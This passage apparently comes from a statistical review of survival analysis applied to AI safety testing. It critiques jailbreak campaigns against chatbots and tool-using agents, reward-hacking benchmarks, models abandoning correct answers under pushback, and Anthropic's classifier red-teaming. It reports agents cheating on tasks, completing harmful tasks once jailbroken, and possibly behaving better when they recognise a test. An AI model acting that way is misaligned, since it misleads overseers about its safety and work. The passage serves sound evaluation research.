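| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | between 6 and 10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.93 | more than 10 |

The published medians can't be Kaplan-Meier medians, although Topol describes them as coming from the survival curves. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 both have a published median of 2 attempts, but neither curve had fallen to one half by then. Llama 3.2 resisted all ten attempts on 90% of requests, so its curve stayed at or above 0.9, and Phi-3's was still at 0.57 after attempt 5. The figures make sense only as medians among the requests where the model gave way, which is why the two models have the same median even though Llama 3.2 gave way on 10% of requests and Phi-3 on 52%.

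Some of the per-category medians are based on a single broken request. For misinformation, Topol contrasts a median of 1 for Phi-3 with 7 for Llama 3.2 and 8 for Qwen3. Llama 3.2 broke on only one of the 20 misinformation requests, so its median is the time of that break. Qwen3 broke on three. According to the table's note, a dash marks rows where more than half the requests were unbroken. Nine of the 12 rows fit that description, but only one has a dash.

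The curves support the main finding that Phi-3 is much weaker than the other two models. The log-rank statistic is 24.9 for Phi-3 against Llama 3.2 and 31.2 against Qwen3, with p below 0.0001 in both cases. Between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 it is 0.49 (p = 0.48), which is unsurprising because one model broke six times and the other four. All three models received the same 60 requests, but the ordinary log-rank test treats the groups as unrelated samples. A test that compared the models request by request could make better use of the data.

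The evidence for differences by category is weaker. Topol concludes that Qwen3 is more resilient than Llama 3.2 on general harm, with p = 0.037. Qwen3 had no breaks and Llama 3.2 had four, out of 20 requests each. An exact test on those counts, which doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, gives p = 0.11. The paper reports 12 log-rank tests, and with that many, a p-value of 0.037 would not be surprising even if the two models were equally robust in this category.

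The curves also show when the breaks occurred, which the ASR does not. Of Phi-3's 31 breaks, 26 came in the first five attempts and five in the next five. The average hazard therefore fell from about 11% per attempt to about 3%, which could simply be because the easiest requests broke first. The other two models had too few breaks to establish a trend, although Topol calls their hazards largely constant.

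Judge error could account for many of the breaks recorded on the two stronger models. On 749 cases with human labels, the judge agreed with people 76.5% of the time, disagreed 17.1% of the time and was inconclusive on the rest. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of responses in the experiment, about 10% of safe requests would have a false break within ten attempts, which is as large as Llama 3.2's entire ASR. Phi-3's ASR is too high to explain this way unless the judge wrongly flagged responses several times as often.

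### Counting strategies against tool-using agents

The second study, by Talokar and colleagues, used a more capable attacker and agents that could use tools. Its 176 prompts came from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and covered 44 tasks with four wordings each. For each prompt, an automated attacker tried up to ten strategies, each a plan with several stages. The event was the first strategy in which a judge model found that the agent had completed every stage.

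The paper plots Kaplan-Meier discovery curves and summarises each with a number it calls restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD). If Dis(s) is the height of the discovery curve, 1 − Ŝ(s), at strategy s, then

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

In a campaign with equal limits, RMJD is the average of the prompts' scores. A prompt that breaks at the first strategy scores 10, one that breaks at the second scores 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. An unbroken prompt scores 0, so a higher RMJD means a weaker agent. If two agents each break on half of the prompts, one always at the first strategy and the other always at the tenth, their RMJDs are 5 and 0.5.

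RMJD and ASR can also rank attacks differently. An attack that breaks 40% of prompts, all at the first strategy, has an RMJD of 4.0, while one that breaks 60%, all at the sixth, has an RMJD of 3.0. If the limit were 30 strategies and no more prompts broke, the values would be 12 and 15, and the order would reverse. RMJD is therefore useful for comparing campaigns with the same limit, and a report should give the curve alongside it.

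The table shows results for the five agents the study tested in English. AgentHarm scores measure, from 0 to 100, how many of a task's required actions the agent carried out. Each prompt receives the highest score from any strategy tried. The ASR column averages the published rates for prompts with and without hints about which tools to use.

| Agent | Score, single prompt | Score, up to 5 strategies | Score, up to 10 strategies | ASR within 10 strategies |
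|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

According to Talokar and colleagues, RMJD ranks the agents in a similar order to the AgentHarm scores. In this experiment, the final success rate would have been enough to identify the weakest and strongest agents, and the curves are mainly useful for showing how many strategies an attacker needs. Raising the limit from five strategies to ten increased the scores by only three to five points.

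The paper reports that its method more than doubled Qwen3-Next's score compared with a single prompt. Part of that difference reflects unequal exposure, because the method had up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each and kept the best score. An agent that resists also faces more strategies than one that breaks early, which gives it more chances to receive a high partial score and probably makes the gap in scores between strong and weak agents look smaller than it is. Event times avoid this second problem, because a prompt that breaks at strategy 2 and one that holds for all ten are each in the risk set only for the strategies they faced.

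The 176 prompts cover 44 tasks, each worded four ways, so they are not independent tests. GPT-5.1's published ASR on prompts without hints is 49.8% ± 10.2. That margin is about what 88 independent prompts would give, but these prompts cover only 44 tasks. The paper's Greenwood intervals also treat the prompts as independent. If results for any two wordings of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would carry about as much information as 70 independent prompts, and the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide.

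Judge error is less of a concern here than for the small models. Human checkers reviewed 260 of the judge's decisions about whether a stage was complete. They found that 99% of the completions it reported were real (a precision of 0.99) and that it caught 94% of the real completions (a recall of 0.94). A jailbreak requires several stages, so a missed completion could still delay the recorded event or keep it from being recorded.

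Talokar and colleagues also tested a safety instruction in the system prompt, the text an agent receives before the user's messages. With up to five strategies, the instruction lowered Qwen3-Next's harmful-task score by 37% on average across seven languages, and its harmless-task score by about 6%. A reduction at one budget could mean that the instruction prevents some jailbreaks or that it only delays them beyond the fifth strategy. A tester could distinguish these by running a longer campaign with and without the instruction and checking whether the gap between the discovery curves closes.

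### Rates per run and the length of a run

Agent tests often report the share of runs in which something went wrong. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, uses this measure for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Its headline figure is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. This was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

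The share of runs in which an agent cheats doesn't account for exposure, meaning how many steps or minutes the agent had in which to cheat. Suppose two agents both have a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat at each step. If one takes ten steps per run and the other takes 100, they will cheat in about 1% and 9.5% of runs. The rate per run is the right measure for someone who hands over whole tasks like those in the test and cares only whether cheating occurs. It is less suitable for predicting behaviour on longer tasks, or for telling whether one agent has a higher rate because it is more inclined to cheat or because it works for longer.

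*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence on how much exposure matters. It tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat. The share of runs with cheating rose from 11.8% on the standard tasks to 19.6% on the harder ones for OpenAI's o3, and from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o. The harder tasks were also longer, with a median of 23 tool calls in successful honest runs, compared with 12 for the standard tasks.

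If those medians approximate exposure, o3's hazard was about 1.0% per call on the standard tasks and 0.9% on the harder ones, so longer runs alone could explain the increase in its cheating rate per run. GPT-4o's hazard per call more than doubled, from 0.08% to 0.18%. These estimates are rough because cheating runs may be shorter than honest ones and the medians are not specific to each model, but they show that a higher rate per run on harder tasks can have different explanations for different models.

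The benchmark also linked tasks into chains in which each task depended on earlier results, with a 15-minute limit per task. The share of runs with cheating generally rose with chain length, and averaged 8.1% for chains of five in the main task set. If the hazard were the same at every task, we would expect from that figure a rate of about 11% for chains of seven, but the rate jumped at length five and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks, since the fifth was the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

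In a single set of runs followed over time, the share that have cheated at least once can only stay the same or rise, so the slight fall must come from differences between the chains, including chance differences, as each model attempted only five chains of each length. The benchmark's software logged every command and every file the agents read or wrote. A researcher could use such logs to find when each agent first cheated and plot a survival curve against tool calls, which would show how much of the difference between short and long chains comes from exposure.

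Gray Swan does report exposure for its public red-teaming contests. One set of results has 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% per attempt, with each user message counting as an attempt. Even this rate needs care, because only 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers (26%) had at least one break. The red teamers sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, with a 2.8% chance of success each time, virtually all of them would have had a break. Either a minority sent most of the messages, or success rates differed greatly between participants and their targets, or both.

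## Models of the hazard, with and without explanatory variables

The Kaplan-Meier estimate puts no restriction on how the hazard changes from one attempt to the next, but its curve ends at the longest budget anyone tried. A model of the hazard replaces the separate steps of the curve with a formula with a few unknown numbers, called parameters. The formula can extend the curve past that budget and include explanatory variables, such as the language of an attack, but it may not match how the hazard actually changes.

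### The likelihood of censored data

The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the recorded data most probable. A request that broke at attempt t contributes the probability of breaking there, P(T = t) = h(t) × S(t − 1). A request that was still unbroken when the tester stopped after attempt t contributes only its survival, S(t). With t_i for the recorded time of request i and δ_i for its event indicator, the likelihood is the product over all requests of

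P(T = t_i)^δ_i × S(t_i)^(1 − δ_i)

The exponents leave only the first factor when δ_i = 1 and only the second when δ_i = 0. The calculation can omit the probabilities of the tester's decisions to stop because, under independent censoring, they don't depend on the parameters.

In the ten-request example, R3 broke at attempt 3 and contributes (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3) to the likelihood. R2 was abandoned after two attempts and contributes (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)). Each attempt therefore adds one factor, h if the request broke on that attempt and 1 − h if it held. The likelihood is the same as for 54 separate yes-or-no trials, so ordinary software for yes-or-no data can fit the model.

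The simplest model is the geometric one, with the same hazard p at every attempt. Five of the 54 attempts were breaks and 49 were not, so the likelihood is p⁵(1 − p)⁴⁹. Its logarithm is 5 log p + 49 log(1 − p), and setting the slope to zero gives

5/p − 49/(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/54 = 0.093

The geometric model assumes that every attempt has the same probability of a break and estimates it as the number of breaks per attempt, the simple rate from the previous section. Here that rate is 5/54, so estimated survival at attempt 10 is (49/54)¹⁰ = 0.38, against a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.34. The median is attempt 8 under the geometric model and attempt 9 under Kaplan-Meier. With the same interval method for both, the 95% range for survival at attempt 10 is 10% to 67% under the geometric model and 5% to 67% under Kaplan-Meier. The geometric model's range is slightly narrower because it uses all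 54 attempts to estimate a single probability.

Kaplan-Meier is the opposite extreme of the same calculation. If every attempt number has its own hazard, the likelihood is largest when each h(t) equals d_t/n_t, the share of the risk set that broke there, and the result is the Kaplan-Meier curve. The models below use more than one parameter and fewer than one per attempt. (If a campaign has no breaks at all, the estimated hazard is zero, and the useful result is an upper bound.)

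### Exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves

Three formulas for the hazard are common when time or effort is measured on a continuous scale, such as hours or dollars. Each has a scale parameter λ, which stretches the time axis, and two also have a shape parameter k.

| Model | S(t) | Hazard | What the hazard can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−t/λ) | 1/λ | Stay constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/λ)^k) | (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1) | Fall (k < 1), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k > 1) |
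| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/λ)^k) | (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1) / (1 + (t/λ)^k) | Fall throughout (k ≤ 1), or rise and then fall (k > 1) |

The exponential model is the continuous version of the geometric model. Its estimated hazard is the number of events divided by the total time under observation. All three formulas also work for counts of attempts, with S(t − 1) − S(t) as the probability of a break at attempt t.

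A tester can check each formula by plotting the Kaplan-Meier estimate on a scale that would turn the formula into a straight line. For the exponential, −log Ŝ(t) should rise in proportion to t. For the Weibull, log(−log Ŝ(t)) should be a straight line against log t, with slope k. For the log-logistic, the log of the odds of having broken, log((1 − Ŝ(t))/Ŝ(t)), should also be a straight line against log t. A cruder check is to compare hazards early and late in the campaign. The ten requests had three breaks in the 39 attempts up to the fifth round (7.7%) and two in the 15 attempts after it (13.3%). With so few breaks, this difference is not evidence for or against a constant hazard.

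A model that fits the data well can still be unreliable beyond their range. Suppose that in a large campaign with ten attempts per request, 80% of requests hold through attempt 2 and 50% through attempt 10. A Weibull curve with k = 0.70 and a log-logistic curve with k = 0.86 both pass through these two points, and they differ by less than one percentage point at every attempt from 1 to 10. It would take thousands of requests to tell them apart. But at 100 attempts, 3% of requests are still unbroken under the Weibull curve and 12% under the log-logistic curve. At 1,000 attempts, the shares are about one in 50 million and one in 54. A forecast for an attacker with 1,000 attempts would therefore depend far more on the choice of formula than on the data. Both curves also fall toward zero, so both assume that every request eventually breaks.

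The shape of a fitted curve also doesn't show how the hazard changes within a single case. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a log-logistic or Weibull curve fitted to a whole set of tasks can arise from constant hazards, provided its shape parameter is at most 1 and the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The same curve can also arise from hazards that rise within every task. This limitation applies to the Weibull curves several researchers have fitted to agents' success on tasks of different lengths.

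### Regression on the hazard

The factor-per-attempt form of the likelihood makes it easy to add explanatory variables. The analyst makes a table with one row per attempt or step and fits a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + βx

Here α_t is a separate baseline for each step, x is the explanatory variable and exp(β) is an odds ratio. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this model on 84,540 runs of eight language models. The task copied the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps the agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one, which ended the run and counted as the event. The event occurred in about one run in six.

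Telling the agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 8.65, compared with an adult persona. Letting agents see what other agents did made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.99). Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.10. Small changes per step add up over a run. An agent with an adult persona and a 1% hazard at every step would last all 20 steps 82% of the time, and the odds ratio of 8.65 for a child persona would lower that to 19%.

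The regression gives all eight models the same α_t, apart from a constant shift, so it assumes their hazards rise and fall together. The survival curves are inconsistent with this assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues describe some models as nearly flat, others as failing mostly at the start, and others as having an early and a late peak. The odds ratios therefore average over different patterns, and an effect could be large early in one model's runs and absent later.

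The Cox proportional hazards model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, makes a similar assumption on a continuous clock:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any form. Raising x by one unit multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every time, exp(β), called the hazard ratio. Cox's method estimates β without estimating the baseline. Suppose one request in Telugu and three in English are at risk, and one of the four breaks. If the hazard ratio for Telugu is θ, the probability that the Telugu request is the one that breaks is h₀θ/(h₀θ + 3h₀) = θ/(θ + 3), and h₀ cancels. The product of such terms over all events is the partial likelihood. When time is counted in attempts, several requests often break at the same count, so the calculation needs an adjustment for ties.

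Talokar and colleagues fitted a Cox model to compare attack languages, with a separate baseline for each harmful request. The model compares each request only with itself in other languages, so differences in difficulty between requests don't affect the hazard ratios. Requests with no failures under any of the ten strategies in any language don't contribute to the estimates. Of the 18 hazard ratios against English (six languages, three agents), five had 95% intervals that excluded 1, none of them for GPT-5.1. For Qwen3-Next, the intervals were 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu and 0.62 to 0.98 for Hindi. For Gemini 3 Flash, they were 1.04 to 1.64 for French, 1.11 to 1.79 for Ukrainian and 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu.

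Chance alone would produce about one such interval in 18, so some of these differences are probably real. But the six ratios for each agent share one English campaign, and an unusually weak result in English would raise all six. Poor tool use, rather than refusals, could also explain the Telugu result. The conversation logs suggest that Qwen3-Next often went along with the request in Telugu but used the tools badly, so its output didn't count as a jailbreak. A low hazard can therefore reflect an agent's lack of ability as well as its safety.

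### Models that stretch time

An accelerated failure time (AFT) model puts the explanatory variables on the time scale:

log T = μ + σε, with μ = βx

Here ε is random variation and σ is its size. If a safety instruction raises μ by log 2, every request takes twice as many attempts to break, so a median of 5 attempts becomes 10. The multiplier, here 2, is the acceleration factor. It is often easier for a tester to interpret than a hazard ratio because it expresses the change in attacker effort.

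The distribution chosen for ε determines the form of the survival curve. One choice gives the Weibull model with k = 1/σ, whose hazard is k × t^(k−1) × exp(−kμ). A change in μ multiplies this hazard by the same number at every time, so a Weibull AFT model is also a proportional hazards model. With k = 0.7, for example, doubling all times multiplies the hazard by 2^(−0.7), or about 0.62. The log-logistic model is not a proportional hazards model, because its hazard ratios approach 1 over time.

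Some explanatory variables, such as the length of the conversation so far, change during a run. In the logistic and Cox models, each row can hold the value at that step, which must be based only on what had happened by then. If an analyst gives every row the total for the whole conversation, the model receives information from the future, including how long the conversation lasted.

### *Time-To-Inconsistency*

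*Time-To-Inconsistency*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, fits both Cox and AFT models to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5. The data come from a benchmark that Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, describe in *Firm or Fickle?* The benchmark has multiple-choice questions with known answers and eight stock follow-up messages that challenge the model's answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a wrong answer.

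The study used 700 questions on 39 subjects and kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The event was the first later answer that differed from it, and time was measured in follow-up messages, up to eight. The study treated conversations that stayed correct throughout as right-censored. If each of the nine models was asked each question once, there were at most 6,300 conversations, so 36,951 overstates the independent information. The Cox model's error margins account for dependence within a conversation, but not for dependence between conversations that share a question.

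The explanatory variables were model, subject area, difficulty, message length and three measures of semantic drift, or change in meaning. The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance between a user message and the previous one. Context-to-prompt drift is the distance between the message and the conversation so far. Cumulative drift is the sum of prompt-to-prompt drift up to and including the current turn.

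They trained the regressions and a random survival forest on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The forest averages many decision trees and assumes no formula for the hazard. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations for which a model correctly predicts which fails first. Guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of surviving a turn and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column averages it over the eight turns.

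| Model | C-index | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, drift effects differing by language model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal AFT | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Log-logistic AFT | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| Weibull AFT, drift effects differing by language model | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The paper concludes that AFT models are superior and that violations of proportional hazards explain the Cox models' poor scores. It tests for these violations with Schoenfeld residuals. At each event, the residual is the difference between the failing case's value of a variable and its expected value under the model among the cases still at risk. A trend in the residuals over time means the variable's effect is changing. For the basic Cox model, the test gave p = 0.032 for prompt-to-prompt drift, 0.067 for context-to-prompt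 drift and 0.156 for cumulative drift. When the effects could differ by language model, the p-values were 0.021, 0.045 and 0.089, and the differences between language models violated the assumption most clearly (p = 0.003). There was no sign of a violation for message length.

These tests can't explain the gap in Brier scores, because the best-scoring model, a Weibull AFT, also assumes proportional hazards and restricts the baseline more than Cox does. The Cox scores are also too poor for that explanation. The Cox models ranked the conversations well but scored 0.344, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting 50% for every conversation at every turn. It seems more likely that the researchers made an error when converting the Cox results into probabilities.

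The log-normal model has a Brier score of 0.000 at turn 8, which would mean that it predicted almost perfectly which conversations survived, but its C-index of 0.872 shows that its predictions were less accurate than that. The Brier score may be this low because observation stops at turn 8, so the scoring includes no conversation known to have lasted longer. A model that predicted failure by turn 8 for every conversation would then score perfectly.

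The AFT models had another advantage over the Cox models because they used one summary of drift for each whole conversation instead of the drift at each turn. If those summaries stop at the first wrong answer, they partly reveal when it came. A forecast made at turn 3 could not use them because the later turns would not have happened yet.

An early preprint of *Time-To-Inconsistency* and the final version report the same C-indices, Brier scores and test results but interpret them differently. The preprint inferred from the Schoenfeld tests that the risk of failure "accelerates" as a conversation goes on. That doesn't follow, since a Cox model allows the baseline hazard to rise or fall in any way. An appendix to the final version correctly concludes that the effect of drift changes from turn to turn, and treats the Cox hazard ratios as descriptive averages. The final version also adds the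 search settings for each model and a working version of the risk monitor that the preprint only proposed. According to the abstract, the monitor flags most failing conversations several turns ahead with modest false alerts.

### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

Both versions report that a sudden change between messages raises the hazard, while cumulative drift is "protective". In the preprint, hazard ratios range from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o for prompt-to-prompt drift, and from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for cumulative drift. The preprint suggests that models adapt after several shifts, or that the pressure of the messages fades.

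One objection is that conversations accumulate more drift the longer they survive. Suppose every message has a 20% chance of changing the model's answer, whatever came before, and every change of message adds 0.5 to the total. A conversation that fails at turn 2 ends with a total of 0.5, and one that lasts eight turns ends with 3.5. High totals would go with long survival even though drift had no effect on it. Any analysis that uses end-of-conversation totals has this flaw, and the AFT models may use them.

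The Cox model, as the paper defines it, avoids the flaw because it compares conversations at the same turn, using drift up to that turn. In the example, every conversation still going at turn 5 has a total drift of 2.0, so the model would correctly show no effect. The simple form of the objection therefore doesn't refute the Cox result.

A subtler form of selection might make past drift look protective. Suppose half of all conversations are firm, with a 5% hazard after any message, and half are shaky, with a hazard of 10% after a small change and 60% after a large one. Some conversations start with a small change and others with a large one, and all the survivors then face a large change. Among survivors that started with a small change, 49% are shaky and the hazard is 32%. Among those that started with a large one, only 30% are shaky, because more of the shaky ones have already failed, and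 the hazard is 21%. The hazard ratio for more past drift is therefore 0.67, even though no conversation has adapted to the drift.

The benchmark's design adds another problem, because past drift may partly reflect which messages are still to come. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the tester either repeats one message or sends all eight stock messages in random order. Repeating one message produces no prompt-to-prompt drift, so almost all the drift comes from the order of the eight. Once a conversation has included the messages most likely to change the model's answer, only milder ones are left, and the regression has no variable for the type of message.

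The two hazard ratios also can't be interpreted separately, because the current jump is part of the cumulative total. A jump of one unit therefore multiplies the hazard by both ratios. For Qwen, the preprint's ratio for the current jump is 2.8. If both variables are in their original units, multiplying this by a ratio for cumulative drift between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a net effect between 0.56 and 2.2, so a jump could either lower or raise the hazard. One unit is a very large change, equal to the distance between two texts whose embeddings have nothing in common.

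One of the paper's own results suggests the opposite. The paper describes the high-risk group, which failed soonest, as the quarter of conversations with the *most* cumulative drift, which would mean that cumulative drift went with early failure. That description is probably a mistake, because the group's median ranges from 4.1 to 4.6 turns across the regression models, and a fixed quarter of the conversations would have only one median. The groups more likely reflect each model's predicted risk, in which case they don't show how drift alone relates to failure.

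A direct experiment would be easy because the tester chooses the messages. The tester could arrange the same eight messages in orders with high or low total drift, assign the orders at random, and count every conversation from the first message, including those that fail immediately. If drift protects against failure, more conversations in the high-drift group should survive all eight messages. Without such an experiment, selection and message order explain the lower hazard at least as well as adaptation does, so developers have no good reason to treat accumulated drift as a safeguard.

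## What a campaign with one success or none can show

Fitting a hazard model requires events, and campaigns against the best-defended systems produce very few. In a search for a universal jailbreak, hundreds of people may work for weeks and find one or none. A short calculation from the hours spent without success still gives an upper bound on the hazard, though even a count of zero doesn't mean the hazard is zero.

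### The bound from zero events

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ per hour (the exponential model) and testers spend E hours in total without a success. The probability of that outcome is exp(−λE), which shrinks as λ grows. The 95% upper bound is the λ at which it has fallen to 5%:

exp(−λE) = 0.05, so λ = −log(0.05)/E = 2.996/E, or about 3/E

On a clock of attempts, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 3/n after n failed attempts.

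After 3,000 hours without a success, the upper bound on the hazard is 0.001 per hour. At that hazard, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 hours is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The true hazard may be far lower, so 63% is a worst case and not a forecast, but the test can't rule it out.

The bound also gives the amount of testing that a strong claim needs. The chance of failure over F future hours is below a small number ε only if the hazard is below about ε/F, so testers need E = 3F/ε hours without a failure. To show that the chance is below 1%, they need 300 failure-free hours for every future hour the claim covers.

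One success in E hours raises the upper bound from 3.0/E to 4.7/E. The two-sided 95% interval then runs from 0.025/E to 5.6/E, so its ends differ by a factor of 220.

### Anthropic's campaigns of 2025

The 3,000 hours in the example match a figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested a prototype of a defence by the AI company Anthropic. The defence uses separate models to screen a language model's inputs and outputs for dangerous weapons-related content. The researchers invited 405 people to a paid competition and estimate that 183 actively took part. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw out answers to all ten test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine contained answers to more than six questions.

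The paper's central estimate of testing time is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though its headline figure is "over 3,000". The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and the testers' own reports of their hours, and they warn that it may be too high. The upper bound on the hazard is 0.0006 per hour at the central estimate, 0.0009 at the low end of the interval and 0.0004 at the high end. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the bound applies to a system too restrictive to deploy.

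Even the count of zero depends on which events count as successes. One report seemed to be a success, but the researchers traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the output. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifiers. An estimate of how long the whole system would resist attack should include it, and one event in 4,720 hours raises the upper bound to 0.0010 per hour.

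A public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Anthropic's web account of the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Counting only the universal method as an event gives an estimated hazard of 0.00027 per hour, with a 95% interval of 0.000007 to 0.0015. Counting all four successes would quadruple the estimate.

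The demonstration doesn't contradict the earlier result. If the hazard was the same in both campaigns, a single success in their combined 8,420 hours had a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration.

### Where the assumptions fail

The bound assumes a constant hazard, exposure that resembles real use, independent testers, and a judge that misses nothing. Red teaming violates the first three assumptions, and its judges are imperfect to varying degrees. Long agent runs can violate all four.

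If the hazard is constant, 3,000 people working for an hour each count the same as 30 people working for 100 hours each. The demonstration gives some reason to doubt that the hazard is constant. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. With a constant hazard and equal effort each day, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days is (2/7)⁴, or under 1%. Effort may have risen after Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, but the pattern also fits progress that builds up over several days.

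Reported discovery times suggest the same. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later campaigns, four universal jailbreaks of one system took an average of 27 hours each by the finders' own estimates, and the only one found against another system took 100 hours. Active testers of the 2025 prototype spent an average of about 26 hours each, and participants in the demonstration spent an average of 11. If every prototype tester had spent the average time and nobody could succeed in the first 20 hours, only about 1,060 of the 4,720 hours would be informative, and the bound on the hazard after hour 20 would be 0.0028 per hour instead of 0.0006. Similarly, 3,000 one-hour agent runs provide no direct evidence about the tenth hour of a longer run.

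Exposure is unrepresentative if future attackers differ from the testers. In a case reported by Cunningham and colleagues, participants in a paid campaign sent 569,000 queries to one system without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound on the success rate of about five per million queries. Experts outside the campaign then found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bound didn't apply to these experts, though it may have been right for the participants.

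A campaign can also underestimate how long a real attacker would need. Anthropic points out that participants in the demonstration had an automatic grader that checked whether an answer was good enough, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would lack the grader and might face a defence that changes in response to the attack.

An agent's test tasks may differ from real work, and the agent may notice the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness (signs that the model recognises a test). If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, failure-free test hours understate its hazard in real use.

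Testers who try the same well-known methods are not independent. If the prototype's testers had worked in groups of three with identical ideas, their 4,720 hours would have counted as about 1,570 independent hours, and the bound would have tripled. Copies of one agent have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail.

A count of zero contains no false alarms, but the judge may have missed real successes. If it catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sE). The problem is worse in searches for universal jailbreaks, because the judge has to pass every answer. A judge that recognises 95% of good answers would recognise all ten in only 60% of cases if its misses were independent. Most of the prototype's testers could make a second submission, which reduces the number of successes missed. The problem seems to have been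 small in the demonstration, where Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions and that regrading would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. An agent's failure can be harder to spot, since a deleted file or a false statement may go unnoticed long after the run.

### Prior belief and the limits of testing

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the hazard and updates it with the test result. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ). Multiplying by exp(−λE), the probability of no successes, gives

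λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b + E)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + E in place of b. The prior number b therefore acts like hours of failure-free testing done before the campaign. Averaging exp(−λF) over the updated distribution gives the chance of getting through F more hours:

((b + E)/(b + E + F))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 treats all hazards as equally plausible before the test. The 95% upper bound is again 3/E, and the chance of F more hours without a failure is E/(E + F). After 3,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure is 25% in the next 1,000 hours and 50% in the next 3,000. With a = 1/2, another common choice when little is known, the chance in the next 1,000 hours is 13%. Both 1,000-hour figures are lower than 63% because they average over all plausible hazards instead of using the upper bound.

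Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again, unless there are other grounds for confidence. With a = 1, a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without failure requires b + E to be 99,000 hours. A campaign of 3,000 hours provides about 3% of that, and the rest has to come from prior belief.

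Experience with jailbreaks gives little support for such a belief. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a conclusion similar to Littlewood and Strigini's. A common target for flight-critical systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/E rule, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With thousands of copies running in parallel, the testing would still take decades.

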